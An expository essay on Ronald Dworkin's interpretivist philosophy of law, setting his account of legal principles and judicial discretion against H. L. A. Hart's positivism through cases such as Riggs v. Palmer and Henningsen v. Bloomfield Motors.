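# Dworkin's interpretivism: legal principles, right answers and law as integrity

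## The positivist account of law that Dworkin attacked

Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013) was an American legal philosopher who argued that what the law requires depends partly on the moral principles that best justify a community's past legal decisions. This position is usually called interpretivism. Dworkin developed it over more than four decades, and from the start he set it against legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends ultimately only on social facts such as enactments and official practice. His main opponent was H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992), his predecessor as Professor of Jurisprudence at Oxford. Fallon (2013), in *In Memoriam*, recalled hearing Dworkin lecture there in 1975 on what makes it true, if it is true, that "The law is that P", a question he and Hart answered differently.

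### What makes a statement of law true

If you buy a faulty phone in a London shop, you have a legal right to have the seller repair or replace it, and a court will enforce that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* uses this example to ask what gives you the right. Part of the answer is that the European Parliament and Council adopted a directive on consumer sales, and the UK Parliament changed its own legislation to give effect to it. Before that, no buyer had this specific right, and now that the UK has left the European Union, its Parliament may abolish it. Dworkin and the positivists both accept that legal rights come and go with what institutions do. They disagree about what else, if anything, is needed for a legislature's vote to create a legal right.

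Dworkin later introduced two terms for discussing this question. A proposition of law is any claim about what the law allows, forbids or entitles people to have. The grounds of law are the facts that make such a claim true. His example, which Duarte d'Almeida (2016) analyses in *The Grounds of Law*, is the proposition that no one may drive over 55 miles an hour in California. Most people think this proposition is true because a majority of the state's legislators said "aye" or raised their hands when a text to that effect was before them.

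Duarte d'Almeida points out that a legislature's vote alone cannot establish a legal speed limit. The vote has that effect only if the legislature has the legal power to set speed limits, and the claim that it has this power is itself a proposition of law with its own grounds. The state's constitution may confer the power, but then one can ask what makes the constitution law. Either these questions never end or they end in something other than another enactment, and a theory of law has to identify what that is.

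### Hart's answer: rules about rules

John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist, held that laws are orders backed by threats, issued by a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart agreed that law rests on a social fact, but he did not think that fact was a habit of obedience. He begins his own account in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, where he asks the reader to picture a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money. If the man gives in, we say that he was obliged to pay, but not that he had an obligation to pay. Austin's theory cannot explain this difference because it treats legal duty as the gunman's threat on a national scale.

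The robbery lacks a rule that people accept. Hart explains acceptance with a traffic signal. An observer who watched a busy street for long enough could predict that cars will stop when the light turns red, much as he predicts rain from clouds. But he would miss what every driver knows, that the red light is a reason to stop and that a driver who ignores it deserves criticism. Hart calls the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. People who take it use rules as standards for their own conduct and other people's, and Hart thought nobody could explain obligation without it.

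Hart then imagines a community that has accepted rules against violence, theft and deception, but has no legislature, courts or officials. He calls rules of this kind, which tell people what they must or must not do, primary rules. A small group with close ties of kinship and belief might live by them, but a larger one would run into trouble. If its members disagreed about what the rules were or how far they reached, they would have no text or official to consult. They could not change a rule deliberately, because rules would grow and decay only as habits shifted, and one person could not even release another from a duty. Disputes over whether somebody had broken a rule would drag on because nobody would have the authority to settle them. He calls these defects uncertainty, static character and inefficiency.

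His remedy for each is a kind of secondary rule, a rule about the primary rules. Rules of change empower people to introduce new rules and repeal old ones, and to alter their own legal position by making wills and contracts. Rules of adjudication empower judges to settle with authority whether someone has broken a rule. The remedy for uncertainty is a rule of recognition, which sets the tests that a standard must pass to count as one of the community's rules. In an early society the test may be only whether a rule appears on a list carved on a public monument, provided that people treat the carving as the proper way to settle doubts. A modern state has several tests, ranked in order, commonly a written constitution, enactment by a legislature and judicial precedent. In England, statute overrides the common law, which judges have built up case by case. But the rule of recognition still admits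 precedent as a source in its own right, although a subordinate one, so Hart warns against concluding that the common law gets its authority from Parliament's silent consent.

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the next chapter of the book, Hart traces the validity of an Oxfordshire County Council by-law to its source. The same reasoning applies to a parking ordinance. Suppose a driver gets a ticket for parking overnight on a street where the council forbids it, and asks whether the ordinance is valid. It is valid because the council made it within the powers, and by the procedure, that a minister's order lays down. The order is valid because a statute empowers the minister to make orders of that type. The statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it, and what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. If the driver asks what makes this last rule valid, nobody can give an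 answer of the same sort, because no further rule supplies a test for it. Hart concludes that this rule, the rule of recognition, is neither valid nor invalid. He compares it to the standard meter bar in Paris. The bar is the ultimate test of all measurement in meters, so it would be odd to say that we merely assume it is correct.

The driver can still ask whether English courts and officials really use the rule, which is a question of fact, and whether a system with this rule at its root deserves support, which is a question of value. The factual question matters most for Hart's theory, because a rule of recognition exists only if people practice it. A parking ordinance can be valid even if every driver ignores it, but there would be no rule of recognition if judges and officials did not share a way of identifying the law. They seldom state the rule, just as players seldom recite the scoring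 rule while they count goals, but it shows in what they do. On Hart's account, private citizens may obey the law out of fear alone, but officials have to accept the rule as a common standard for judging their own work and each other's.

Hart is a positivist because his chain stops at a fact about what a group of people do and accept. Some positivists allow moral tests lower in the chain. For example, a constitution may entrench certain values and invalidate statutes that violate them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such values affect the law only because some institution, or the settled practice of judges, gave them that role.

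### Where the rules run out

A valid ordinance can still leave a case unsettled. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. He first used it in a 1957 lecture at Harvard and returned to it in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. A car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and airplanes are like cars in some ways and unlike them in others, and there is no agreed usage that settles whether the word covers them. Hart called this feature of rules open texture, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Rules of interpretation reduce the difficulty but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words.

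Better drafting would not remove this uncertainty either, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aims are partly unformed. When a council bans vehicles from the park, it decides that peace and quiet are worth excluding cars and buses. It has probably never thought about a child's electric toy car, so it has not decided whether the child's pleasure should give way to a little more quiet. Studying the word "vehicle" will not settle that question. Hart says that whoever has to decide it when the case arises makes a choice between open alternatives.

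For Hart, the judge's conclusion is in effect a choice, but it can be a reasonable one. She has to ask whether the toy car resembles the plain cases closely enough in the relevant respects, and what counts as relevant depends on the aims one can attribute to the rule and on much else in the legal system. Precedent leaves similar room for choice, because a later court may narrow the rule in an earlier case by finding a difference that matters, or widen it by dropping a restriction that no statute or earlier decision requires. In these areas, Hart writes, courts produce rules much as an administrative agency does when a legislature tells it to see that an industry charges a "fair rate". He says the agency's question cannot be treated as if it had one uniquely correct answer, as distinct from a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Dworkin later denied that this is true of the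 questions judges face.

Hart kept the area of choice small. In the same chapter, he attacks the sceptics who held that talk of rules is a myth and that the law is simply whatever the courts decide. He replies that a scorer's ruling may be final, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and a game in which the score was whatever the scorer chose to call it would be a different game. He also argues that a rule survives exceptions no one foresaw: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." He thought officials and citizens mostly guide themselves by rules that call for no fresh judgment from case to case.

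### The three tenets

In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) summarized positivism in three tenets. He treated them as a common core that Austin and Hart had developed differently, and he attacked Hart's version because he thought it was stronger.

According to the first tenet, the law of a community is a set of rules that it uses to determine which conduct the state will punish or compel. These rules are identified by their pedigree, meaning how they were adopted or developed, and not by their content. A parking ordinance, for example, is law because of who passed it and how, whatever its merits. The same test excludes rules that lawyers wrongly claim to be law, and it separates legal rules from the moral and social rules that people follow without the state's enforcement.

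The second tenet is that these valid rules are all the law there is. If none of them clearly covers a case, a judge cannot decide it by applying the law. She has to exercise discretion, which here means looking outside the law for some other standard to guide her in making a new rule or extending an old one. Dworkin understood Hart's remarks on open texture in this way.

The third tenet is that someone has a legal obligation if and only if a valid legal rule requires them to do something or refrain from doing it. Combined with the claim about discretion, this has an awkward result for the owner of the toy car. If the word "vehicle" left his case open and the judge fines him anyway, she is applying a rule she made after he acted, not enforcing a duty he already had.

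Hart later disputed parts of this description. Dworkin's case against positivism began with standards that he thought judges treat as law even though no test of pedigree identifies them. One example was the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong, which a New York court used in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) to stop a murderer from inheriting under his victim's will.

### Grounds and force

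The tenets are claims about the grounds of law, which are what makes it true that someone has a legal right or duty. Dworkin distinguished these from the force of law, which is how strongly the law, once identified, justifies coercion or obedience. A person can know what the law is and still doubt its force. The driver with the parking ticket may be certain that the ordinance is valid and still wonder whether she did wrong to leave her car there while she took an injured neighbor to hospital. A judge may agree that the ordinance is valid and still hesitate to enforce the fine.

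Positivists take the two questions in a fixed order. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the orthodox view, one first finds out what legal rights and duties exist, without making any moral judgment, and only then asks the moral question whether they truly bind. The answer may be that they rarely or never do. Hart marks the same boundary when he observes that someone who goes from calling an enactment valid to calling the system worthy of support has moved from a statement of legal validity to one of value.

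Interpretivism changes this order. If moral principles help to determine which rights a statute creates, some moral reasoning comes before anyone can say what the law is. On the encyclopedia's reading, there is then no further question about whether legal obligations have moral force, because the principles that make them law also give them that force. Dworkin's claim that morality is among the grounds of law goes further than the view that morality decides when one should obey the law, which a positivist could also accept.

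### Dworkin's main works

He reached that claim in stages. "The Model of Rules" (1967) introduced principles as legal standards alongside rules. "Hard Cases" (1975) added an account of what judges should do when no settled rule clearly decides a case. It also introduced Hercules, an imaginary judge with unlimited time and ability. *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) collected both essays and joined them to a theory of individual rights against the state.

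*Law's Empire* (1986), the source of the terms "grounds" and "force", recast Dworkin's theory as an account of interpretation. At its center is integrity, the demand that government act on one coherent set of principles toward everyone. Stavropoulos (2017) describes the book as the fullest and most systematic statement of Dworkin's theory of law. Hart answered it, among other works, in a posthumous postscript to *The Concept of Law*. *Freedom's Law* (1996) applied the approach to the United States Constitution, whose abstract clauses Dworkin read as statements of moral principle. In *Justice in Robes* (2006), he replied to critics and separated the question of what the law requires from other questions about law.

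Dworkin went furthest in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he abandoned the picture of law and morality as two separate systems and treated law as a part of political morality. The paper *Jurisprudence in Justice for Hedgehogs* takes him to be announcing a basic flaw in his earlier outlook, one that had lasted at least through *Law's Empire*.

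## Rules and principles: the argument from Riggs v. Palmer

Dworkin's leading example of a legal principle comes from *Riggs v. Palmer*, a family dispute over a farm in northern New York. In August 1880 Francis Palmer, a widower, made a will that left small legacies to his two daughters, Mrs. Riggs and Mrs. Preston, and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. In 1882 he remarried and gave some sign that he meant to change the will. Elmer, who was sixteen and knew what he stood to inherit, killed him before he could change it. According to Waldron (2025), in *Back to Principles*, Palmer died after drinking rum laced with strychnine, and Elmer, whom a jury convicted of second-degree murder, was out of the reformatory on parole by 1886. The daughters sued to keep Elmer from inheriting. They lost in the lower courts and appealed to the New York Court of Appeals, the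 state's highest court.

### The opinion and the dissent

New York's statutes set out how a person makes, alters or revokes a will, but made no exception for an heir who murders the person who made it. Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority in 1889, conceded that a literal reading of the statutes gave the property to the murderer. He offered two arguments against that reading.

One of Earl's arguments was about what the legislature intended. Lawmakers wanted the people named in a will to get the property, but Earl found it inconceivable that they wanted this for someone who had killed the testator to get it sooner. He relied on an old canon of construction that a case within the words of a statute is still outside the statute if its makers did not intend to include it. To decide what they intended, a judge should imagine asking the lawmaker whether he meant to cover the case, and answer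 as an "upright and reasonable man" would have. Earl mentioned a law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. The law did not apply to a barber who opened a patient's vein there.

Earl also argued, without relying on anyone's intention, that "general, fundamental maxims of the common law" may control the effect of any statute or contract. Under these maxims, no one may profit from his own fraud or acquire property by his own crime. The United States Supreme Court had recently applied them to a man who took out a policy on another man's life and then murdered him. Earl added that Elmer would have gained nothing by seizing the farm by force or compelling his grandfather to sign a will in his favor, so it would be strange if he could gain the farm by killing him.

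Judge John Gray dissented. He said that he would gladly have followed his conscience, but that the matter did not lie "within the domain of conscience". Gray reasoned that the legislature had listed the ways to revoke a will and had forbidden revocation "otherwise". Palmer had used none of those ways, so his will stood, even though he would presumably have disinherited Elmer had he known of the plan. Countries with codes based on Roman law barred murderers from inheriting, but they had passed laws to do so. Gray also thought that taking the estate from Elmer would add to the punishment the criminal law had already imposed. Earl answered that the ruling took nothing from Elmer that he owned and only stopped him from acquiring property by crime.

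The law report on the New York Courts site records that all the judges sided with Earl except Gray and Danforth. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* cites William Meyer's finding that most American courts initially rejected the decision as judicial overreach. New York courts have since cited the decision many hundreds of times.

Dworkin based his argument on the maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong. Earl's argument from intention seems to rely on much the same principle. A positivist might prefer to explain the case by that argument, since what legislators intended is a social fact. But Earl admitted that the legislators had not had such a case in mind, and he imagined consulting a lawmaker whom he stipulated to be upright and reasonable. What an upright person would say about a murderous heir depends on how one ought to treat murderous heirs.

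Waldron also points out that *Riggs* would have been an easy case without the principle, because the will was valid and the statutes were clear. Hart had described judges who look beyond the rules when the rules give no clear answer, as with the toy car in the park. The majority in *Riggs* looked beyond the rules even though they gave a clear answer.

### The Henningsens' car

Dworkin's other main case, *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), was recent when he wrote. Claus Henningsen bought a new car, and his wife was hurt when the steering failed soon afterwards. The contract he had signed limited the manufacturer's liability to replacing defective parts. He could not point to any statute or settled rule that stopped the manufacturer from relying on that clause, but the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the clause did not protect the manufacturer.

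Dworkin listed the standards the court cited in reaching this result. Some favored the manufacturer: a person who signs a contract without reading it is still bound by it, and competent adults should be free to make their own bargains. Others favored the buyer: because cars are both necessary and dangerous, their makers have a special obligation, and courts should examine their sales contracts closely. Courts should also not let themselves be used as instruments of injustice, and they generally refuse to enforce a bargain in which one side has unfairly exploited the other's economic need.

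A lawyer could not have predicted the winner from any of these standards. In Dworkin's reading, the "special obligation" of car makers, for example, means only that a court has less reason to enforce a harsh clause in a contract for a car than in one for neckties. It does not specify any particular duty.

### All or nothing

Dworkin claimed that standards like these differ from rules in their logic, not merely in being vaguer or more important. A rule applies in an all-or-nothing way. If the facts it describes are present, either the rule is valid and its answer must stand, or it is invalid and contributes nothing to the decision. In baseball, a batter who has had three strikes is out. An umpire who accepts that as an accurate statement of the rule cannot give a batter a fourth strike. The exception for when the catcher drops the third strike shows only that this short statement of the rule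 was incomplete. Dworkin held that someone could, at least in theory, list every exception to a rule, and that each addition would make the statement more accurate. Similarly, he argued that if a law requiring three witnesses to a will is valid, a will with two witnesses is invalid, however clearly it records what the testator wanted.

The maxim in *Riggs* works differently. The law often lets people profit from their wrongs. Under adverse possession, someone who trespasses on another person's land for long enough can gain a legal right over it. A worker who breaks his contract to take a better-paid job may owe his old employer damages, but he keeps the new salary. For Dworkin, the maxim gives a judge a reason to decide one way, and in these cases other reasons are stronger. He did not think the cases were exceptions that a more careful statement of the maxim would include. Nobody could finish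 a list of such exceptions, since it would have to cover cases no one has yet imagined, and a longer list would not make the maxim more accurate. The maxim remains part of the law even when other reasons outweigh it, and it may decide a later case.

Dworkin held that principles have weight, so when two of them conflict, a judge has to consider how much each counts in the circumstances. He accepted that nobody can measure this exactly and that people will often disagree about it. If two rules require opposite results in the same case, however, one of them cannot be valid as it stands and must be abandoned or rewritten. A legal system may have further rules for choosing between them, such as a preference for the later or the more specific one.

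Dworkin admitted that the wording of a standard does not always show whether it is a rule or a principle. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade, since a seller who promises goods to one buyer can no longer sell them to another. The Supreme Court treated the provision as a rule but read the word "unreasonable" into it. The provision now works as a rule in form, because a court that finds a restraint unreasonable must strike the contract down, but in substance it is close to a principle, because the court has to weigh many considerations to decide whether the restraint is unreasonable.

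### Is the difference one of kind?

In *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, Dworkin (1972) wrote that one of the main criticisms of his article was that the distinction between rules and principles is untenable. One critic he had in mind was Christie (1968), who in *The Model of Principles* attacked both the framework of rules and principles and the conclusion that principles leave judges without discretion. Another was Joseph Raz, a positivist and former student of Hart, who wrote "Legal Principles and the Limits of Law" (1972).

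Raz objected that Dworkin's account of exceptions depends on how one divides the law into separate rules. The criminal law forbids assault but allows force in self-defense. If self-defense is part of the rule against assault, the two cannot conflict. But the same defense also applies to homicide and other crimes, and writing it into each of them would be clumsy. If self-defense is a separate rule, it conflicts with the rule against assault and defeats it, yet the rule against assault remains valid. For Raz, rules prescribe fairly specific acts and principles prescribe very unspecific ones, with no sharp line between them.

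Dworkin can reply that his point does not depend on how many rules there are. However a lawyer divides the text into rules, the law has settled in advance that a person who acts in self-defense is not guilty of assault, so no judge has to weigh self-defense against the rule on assault. In Riggs, the law had not settled in advance whether the maxim against profiting from one's own wrong overrode the statutes on wills. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but self-defense covers only reasonable force, and judges must still do some weighing to decide what is reasonable, as they do under the Sherman Act.

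Hart's objection is harder to answer. In his postscript he conceded that *The Concept of Law* had said too little about principles, but he used *Riggs* against Dworkin. The statutes on wills were rules, and Elmer's case satisfied their conditions. A principle defeated them in that case, but they continued to govern other wills. So a rule, like a principle, can be outweighed in one case and remain law. Redescribing the case as a contest between the maxim and the principles that justify the statutes does not help, because a rule would then fail to settle a case it covers whenever another principle outweighs the one that justifies it. Hart agreed that principles are broader than rules and more openly connected with values, and that rules are closer to being conclusive, but he thought these were differences of degree.

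Dworkin had instead described the court as using the maxim as a background against which to read the statute, and so justifying a new interpretation of it. After the decision New York had a rule that a murderer may not inherit under his victim's will, which is as all-or-nothing as the rule about three witnesses. This account keeps the logical distinction, but if principles can create exceptions to a rule, and nobody can list in advance the cases in which a principle will prevail, then nobody can list the rule's exceptions either, even in theory. Hart's objection therefore damages what Dworkin said about rules. It does much less harm to his claim that courts rely on standards with weight, which he needed against the positivist picture of law as a set of rules.

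*Two Models of Legal Principles* (Perry, 1997) sets out Raz's better explanation of why rules are conclusive. A rule is partly a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A court that finds two signatures on a will where the law requires three does not ask whether the testator was sincere, because the rule replaces that inquiry. A principle adds to the other reasons without displacing them. This makes the difference between rules and principles one of kind, but it comes with a conception of rules that suits positivism, in which someone adopts a rule and courts then apply it without returning to the principles that justified it. Perry contrasts this with a conception of rules as summaries, in which a court weighs the principles in a type of case and states the result as a general proposition that holds only until the court changes its mind about the balance. Summary rules fit a theory like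 Dworkin's, especially for judge-made law, but they are less conclusive than he claimed rules were.

### The case against legal principles

In the 1990s Larry Alexander and Ken Kress, two American legal theorists, argued in "Against Legal Principles" that legal principles do not exist. In their view there are only the rules that somebody has laid down and the principles of sound morality. Dworkin's legal principles are supposed to be neither. Nobody enacted them, and they may differ from sound morality because they have to account for past decisions, some of which were wrong.

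Suppose a state's courts once mistakenly let a swindler keep his profits. A principle that accounts for this decision must give less weight to the wrongness of profiting from fraud than morality does. If a judge applies that principle to the next swindler, she repeats a moral mistake that no legislature has told her to repeat. She could instead adopt the sound moral principle with an exception for that one old decision. This would fit the past decisions perfectly and be morally better. But then the legal principle would agree with the moral one in every future case, and it is hard to see why it should count as a separate principle.

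Dworkin could answer that a principle with an exception for a single past decision is not really a principle, because it gives no reason why one swindler should do better than another whose conduct was the same. He later defended this demand for consistency under the name of integrity. Perry instead treats the reasoning of earlier courts as presumptively correct, so a later judge should follow it unless her confidence that they made a mistake exceeds some threshold. She then has a reason to apply a principle she doubts, because her predecessors may have understood the matter better than she does.

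Berman (2017), in *For Legal Principles*, thinks that Alexander and Kress have shown at most that legal principles cannot morally justify legal rules and practices, as Dworkin wanted them to. Principles might still exist as basic legal norms that have weight, rest directly on social facts and help to determine what the legal rules are. This defense gives positivists a way to accept principles, but it does not support the moral role that made them important to Dworkin.

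Waldron is more worried about how anyone could agree on what a principle is and how much it weighs. Principles have no official wording. In a single sentence, Earl mentioned fraud, wrong, iniquity and crime, which cover different things. Waldron reports that lawmakers who tried to put the maxim into a statute had difficulty with questions such as whether it prevents a woman from inheriting if a court has convicted her of a lesser form of homicide for killing a husband who beat her. He thinks the role of principles would have looked much less clear if the theory had started from her case instead of Elmer's. He adds that both sides in a lawsuit can appeal to principle. Gray's opinion rested on the principle that courts should give effect to statutes as written so that people can rely on them, and either judge could make his own principle look fundamental.

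### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, has tried to say exactly what weighing involves. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, compares it with the application of a rule. A judge who applies a rule deduces the result from the rule and the facts. A judge who balances two principles, he argues, also derives the result from premises, but the connection is arithmetical. For a measure that would set back one principle (*i*) in order to protect another (*j*), the formula is:

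Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

- Iᵢ is how badly the measure would set back principle *i*, and Iⱼ is how badly principle *j* would suffer without the measure. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the principles, meaning their importance apart from the case. Alexy grades them on the same scale. The right to life, for instance, has more abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes.
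- Rᵢ and Rⱼ measure how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are: certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼).
- Wᵢ,ⱼ is the concrete weight of principle *i* in this case. Above 1, principle *i* prevails; below 1, principle *j* does; at exactly 1 there is a stalemate.

Alexy designed the formula for constitutional rights, but it can illustrate *Riggs*. Let *i* be security of title, the principle that property should pass as a valid will directs, and let *j* be the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. The measure is refusing Elmer the estate. A judge who agrees with Earl might call the setback to security of title moderate (2), since only murderers lose by it, and might find it plausible but not certain (½) that other people will trust their wills less. She might call the setback to the other principle serious (4) if Elmer inherits, and regard it as certain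 (1) that he would be profiting from murder. If the two principles have equal abstract weight, say 2 each, the result is (2 × 2 × ½) / (4 × 2 × 1) = ¼, which is less than 1, so Elmer loses.

A judge who agrees with Gray would use the same formula but choose different grades. She would rate overriding a will the statute protects as serious (4) and certain (1). She might think it only moderately bad (2) for Elmer to inherit, because the state has already punished him. The result is then (4 × 2 × 1) / (2 × 2 × 1) = 2, and Elmer wins.

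The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy replies that courts give reasons for their grades, and that some of the reasons are good. His main example is a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded the officer 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered damages a serious interference with free expression. It rejected damages for the first insult, which it found moderately harmful at most because the magazine had run similar jokes about other people, including the federal president. It accepted damages for the second, which it judged a serious humiliation. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* questions how well Alexy's theory describes the court's work, and argues that the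 theory does not suit decisions in which the court finds a statute unconstitutional.

Even good reasons for the grades courts assign come from outside the formula. Alexy accepts this, and says the same of deduction, which does not show that its own premises are true. The relevant principles must also be chosen before the formula is applied. Gray relied on a further principle, that courts may not add to the punishment the law provides, but this version of the formula can weigh only two. If both judges are right about what is serious, and everything else is equal and certain, the formula gives (4 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 2 × 1) = 1. Alexy concludes that balancing does not determine the outcome in such a case, and the decision is a matter of discretion.

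## Judicial discretion and the test for valid law

Alexy leaves judges discretion only where the principles on the two sides balance exactly. Hart left it to them wherever the rules give no clear answer, as with the toy car in the park. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), Dworkin attacked Hart's claim together with the idea that a rule of recognition identifies all the law there is. His argument goes like this:

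- Judges in hard cases support their decisions by citing principles.
- Some of these principles bind them, so that a judge who ignored one would fail in her duty.
- Standards that bind judges in this way are part of the law.
- No test of pedigree can pick out the principles that bind.
- So the law is not what a rule of recognition identifies.

Nobody disputes that judges cite principles. The replies to Dworkin start with the claims that follow.

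### Three senses of discretion

Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. We might say that the sergeant has discretion because he must judge who is most experienced, or because no superior will review his choice. Dworkin called both of these weak senses of the word. The sergeant has discretion in the strong sense only if the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men he likes, since that order sets no standard for the choice.

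A boxing referee who must award the round to the more aggressive fighter does not have strong discretion, because the rules set the standard he must apply. This is true even if he finds it hard to say which fighter was more aggressive and nobody can overturn his decision. A sergeant who may pick any five men does have strong discretion, but he can still be criticised for picking stupidly or out of spite, though not for disobeying the order.

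Everyone agrees that judges have discretion in the weak senses. A judge must use judgment when no clear rule covers a case, and a supreme court has the last word even when a rule is clear. Neither fact shows that the law leaves a case undecided. Strong discretion matters more to the parties, because if the New Jersey court had it in *Henningsen*, neither side had a legal right to win, and the court held the manufacturer liable on the basis of principles it was free to ignore.

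### Whether principles bind judges

A positivist could say that a court goes outside the law when it cites a principle, and that a "legal principle" is only a summary of what most judges choose to do when no rule settles a case. Dworkin thought this misdescribed how lawyers argue. In his view, if the *Henningsen* court had ignored the special obligation of car makers, lawyers would have said that it had a duty to consider that obligation, and that the Henningsens had a right to have it considered.

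Dworkin answered three arguments that principles cannot bind. One is that they are not the kind of standard that can oblige a judge. He replied that nothing in the logic of a principle prevents it from doing so, and that whether a particular principle binds a particular official has to be decided case by case.

Another argument is that a principle only inclines a judge toward a result, so the final choice remains hers. Dworkin replied that several principles together can require a result even if none does so alone. If a judge concludes that the principles favoring the buyer outweigh those favoring the manufacturer, she has to decide for the buyer. Similarly, length of service and time in combat may both bear on experience without either settling the matter alone, but the sergeant still has to take the five men he judges most experienced.

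The last argument is that principles are too controversial to be law. A lawyer can prove that a rule is valid by pointing to an act of Congress, but she can't prove a principle's weight in the same way. Dworkin conceded this, but pointed out that the sergeant has no conclusive test for experience and the referee has none for aggressiveness, yet each has a duty to reach the best view he can and act on it. This shows that a standard can bind people who disagree about what it requires, but not that there is always a correct answer, a claim Dworkin defended separately.

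Principles also may not settle every case in which Hart found discretion. *Dworkin on Hart*, a set of Pomona College course notes, asks which principle would settle whether a rickshaw counts as a vehicle under Hart's rule banning vehicles from the park, and Dworkin's 1967 article does not supply one.

### Why rules depend on principles

Dworkin also argued that unless some principles bind judges, hardly any rules do. Higher courts sometimes overrule common law rules and reinterpret statutes. In 1966 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, announced that it would depart from its own past decisions "when it appears right to do so". If a court could change a rule whenever it preferred another, the existing rule would not bind it and so, on the positivist account, would not be law.

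A court's freedom to change the rules must therefore have limits, and Dworkin thought that principles set most of them. A judge who wants to change a rule has to show that the change would serve some principle. She also has to take account of principles that count against change, such as respect for precedent and for the legislature's authority, because the old rule would not bind her if she were free to ignore them.

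In *Are there any Rules?*, Endicott (2001) considers this the most damaging part of Dworkin's attack, because it makes every legal standard depend on principles that no rule of recognition identifies. He draws a consequence that Dworkin did not state clearly. If the stronger principles favor changing a rule, the judge already has a duty not to apply it. The rule was therefore not binding when the case reached her, and strictly speaking she has nothing to overrule.

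Endicott imagines a second case with the same facts as *Riggs*, decided a month later. On Dworkin's theory, the new heir would lose because no principle justifies departing from the earlier decision. The fact that the first court had laid down a standard would not be enough to settle the case. Endicott concludes that the theory has no place for a rule that is valid just because someone with authority made it.

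A positivist can agree that something limits overruling without agreeing that the limit is a moral principle. Judicial practice might settle which courts may overrule which decisions, and the House of Lords announced its new practice publicly. But later judges still had to work out when it would be right to depart from an earlier decision.

### Why institutional support is not a formula

If some principles are law, a positivist needs a test to identify them. An obvious test is institutional support, meaning the past decisions and statutes that rely on a principle or reflect it. Dworkin agreed that a lawyer who could cite no such support would probably fail to show that her principle was law. But he denied that anyone could write a formula for how much support a principle needs to count as law, or how much weight a given amount of support gives it.

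To show that past decisions support a principle, a lawyer has to argue about how courts should read statutes, how persuasive various precedents are and what courts should leave to legislatures. These are also questions of principle. Shapiro (2007), in *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate*, takes Dworkin's point to be that a master rule would have to provide for an unlimited number of possibilities. It would also keep changing as principles gained or lost support, whereas Hart's rule of recognition is supposed to be fairly stable.

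Dworkin also thought the rule of recognition could not list the principles, because the list would be out of date before it was half finished. Defining legal principles as whichever ones the community accepts as law would not help, because that gives a judge no way to identify them.

Dworkin traced the principles in *Riggs* and *Henningsen* to a sense of what is appropriate that lawyers and the public had developed over time. He wrote that if people stopped thinking it unfair for wrongdoers to profit from their wrongs, the maxim against this would lose most of its influence even if nobody repealed it. Positivists can use this remark against him, because what lawyers and the public consider appropriate is a social fact.

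### Principles with a pedigree

Hart published no direct reply to the 1967 article in his lifetime. His editors prepared his answer from an unfinished manuscript and published it in 1994 as a postscript to the second edition of *The Concept of Law*. Stavropoulos (2017), in *The Debate That Never Was*, recounts that Dworkin presented a rebuttal at New York University that September. Copies circulated, but the *Harvard Law Review* did not publish it until 2017.

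By then other positivists had been replying to Dworkin for decades. Nino, in *Dworkin and legal positivism*, counts the Argentine jurist Genaro Carrió among the most important early critics. Carrió argued that Hart's test can identify some principles because judges customarily apply them. Hart makes a similar point in the postscript about the maxim in *Riggs*, which courts had consistently invoked in many kinds of case. He adds that a constitution can enact principles as well as rules.

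This reply works for *Riggs*, where Earl relied on earlier decisions, but less well for *Henningsen*. Shapiro points out that no earlier court had applied the principle that car makers owe their customers a special standard of care, yet the New Jersey court felt obliged to apply it. A custom of citing a principle also does not settle how much weight the principle has against a statute, which is what Earl and Gray disagreed about.

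### Raz on standards outside the law

Joseph Raz accepts that judges may have a legal duty to apply principles that have no pedigree, but denies that this makes the principles law. English courts sometimes have to apply French law, for example to a contract made in France, but this does not make it English law. Raz argues that judges can similarly have a duty to apply moral principles that remain outside the law. According to Shapiro, Raz's judge must use the morally best principles rather than whichever ones she prefers, but she still has strong discretion because she has to look beyond the law.

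The analogy shows that a standard can bind judges without belonging to their own legal system, but not that the parties had no rights before the decision. If an English court must apply French law, and French law favors the buyer, the buyer has a right to win before the judge rules. If morality favored the Henningsens just as clearly, and the court had a duty to apply it, they seem to have had the same right. Shapiro reports an intermediate position from Endicott, who thinks that when morality dictates a single solution, the judge lacks strong discretion but still makes new law by adopting it.

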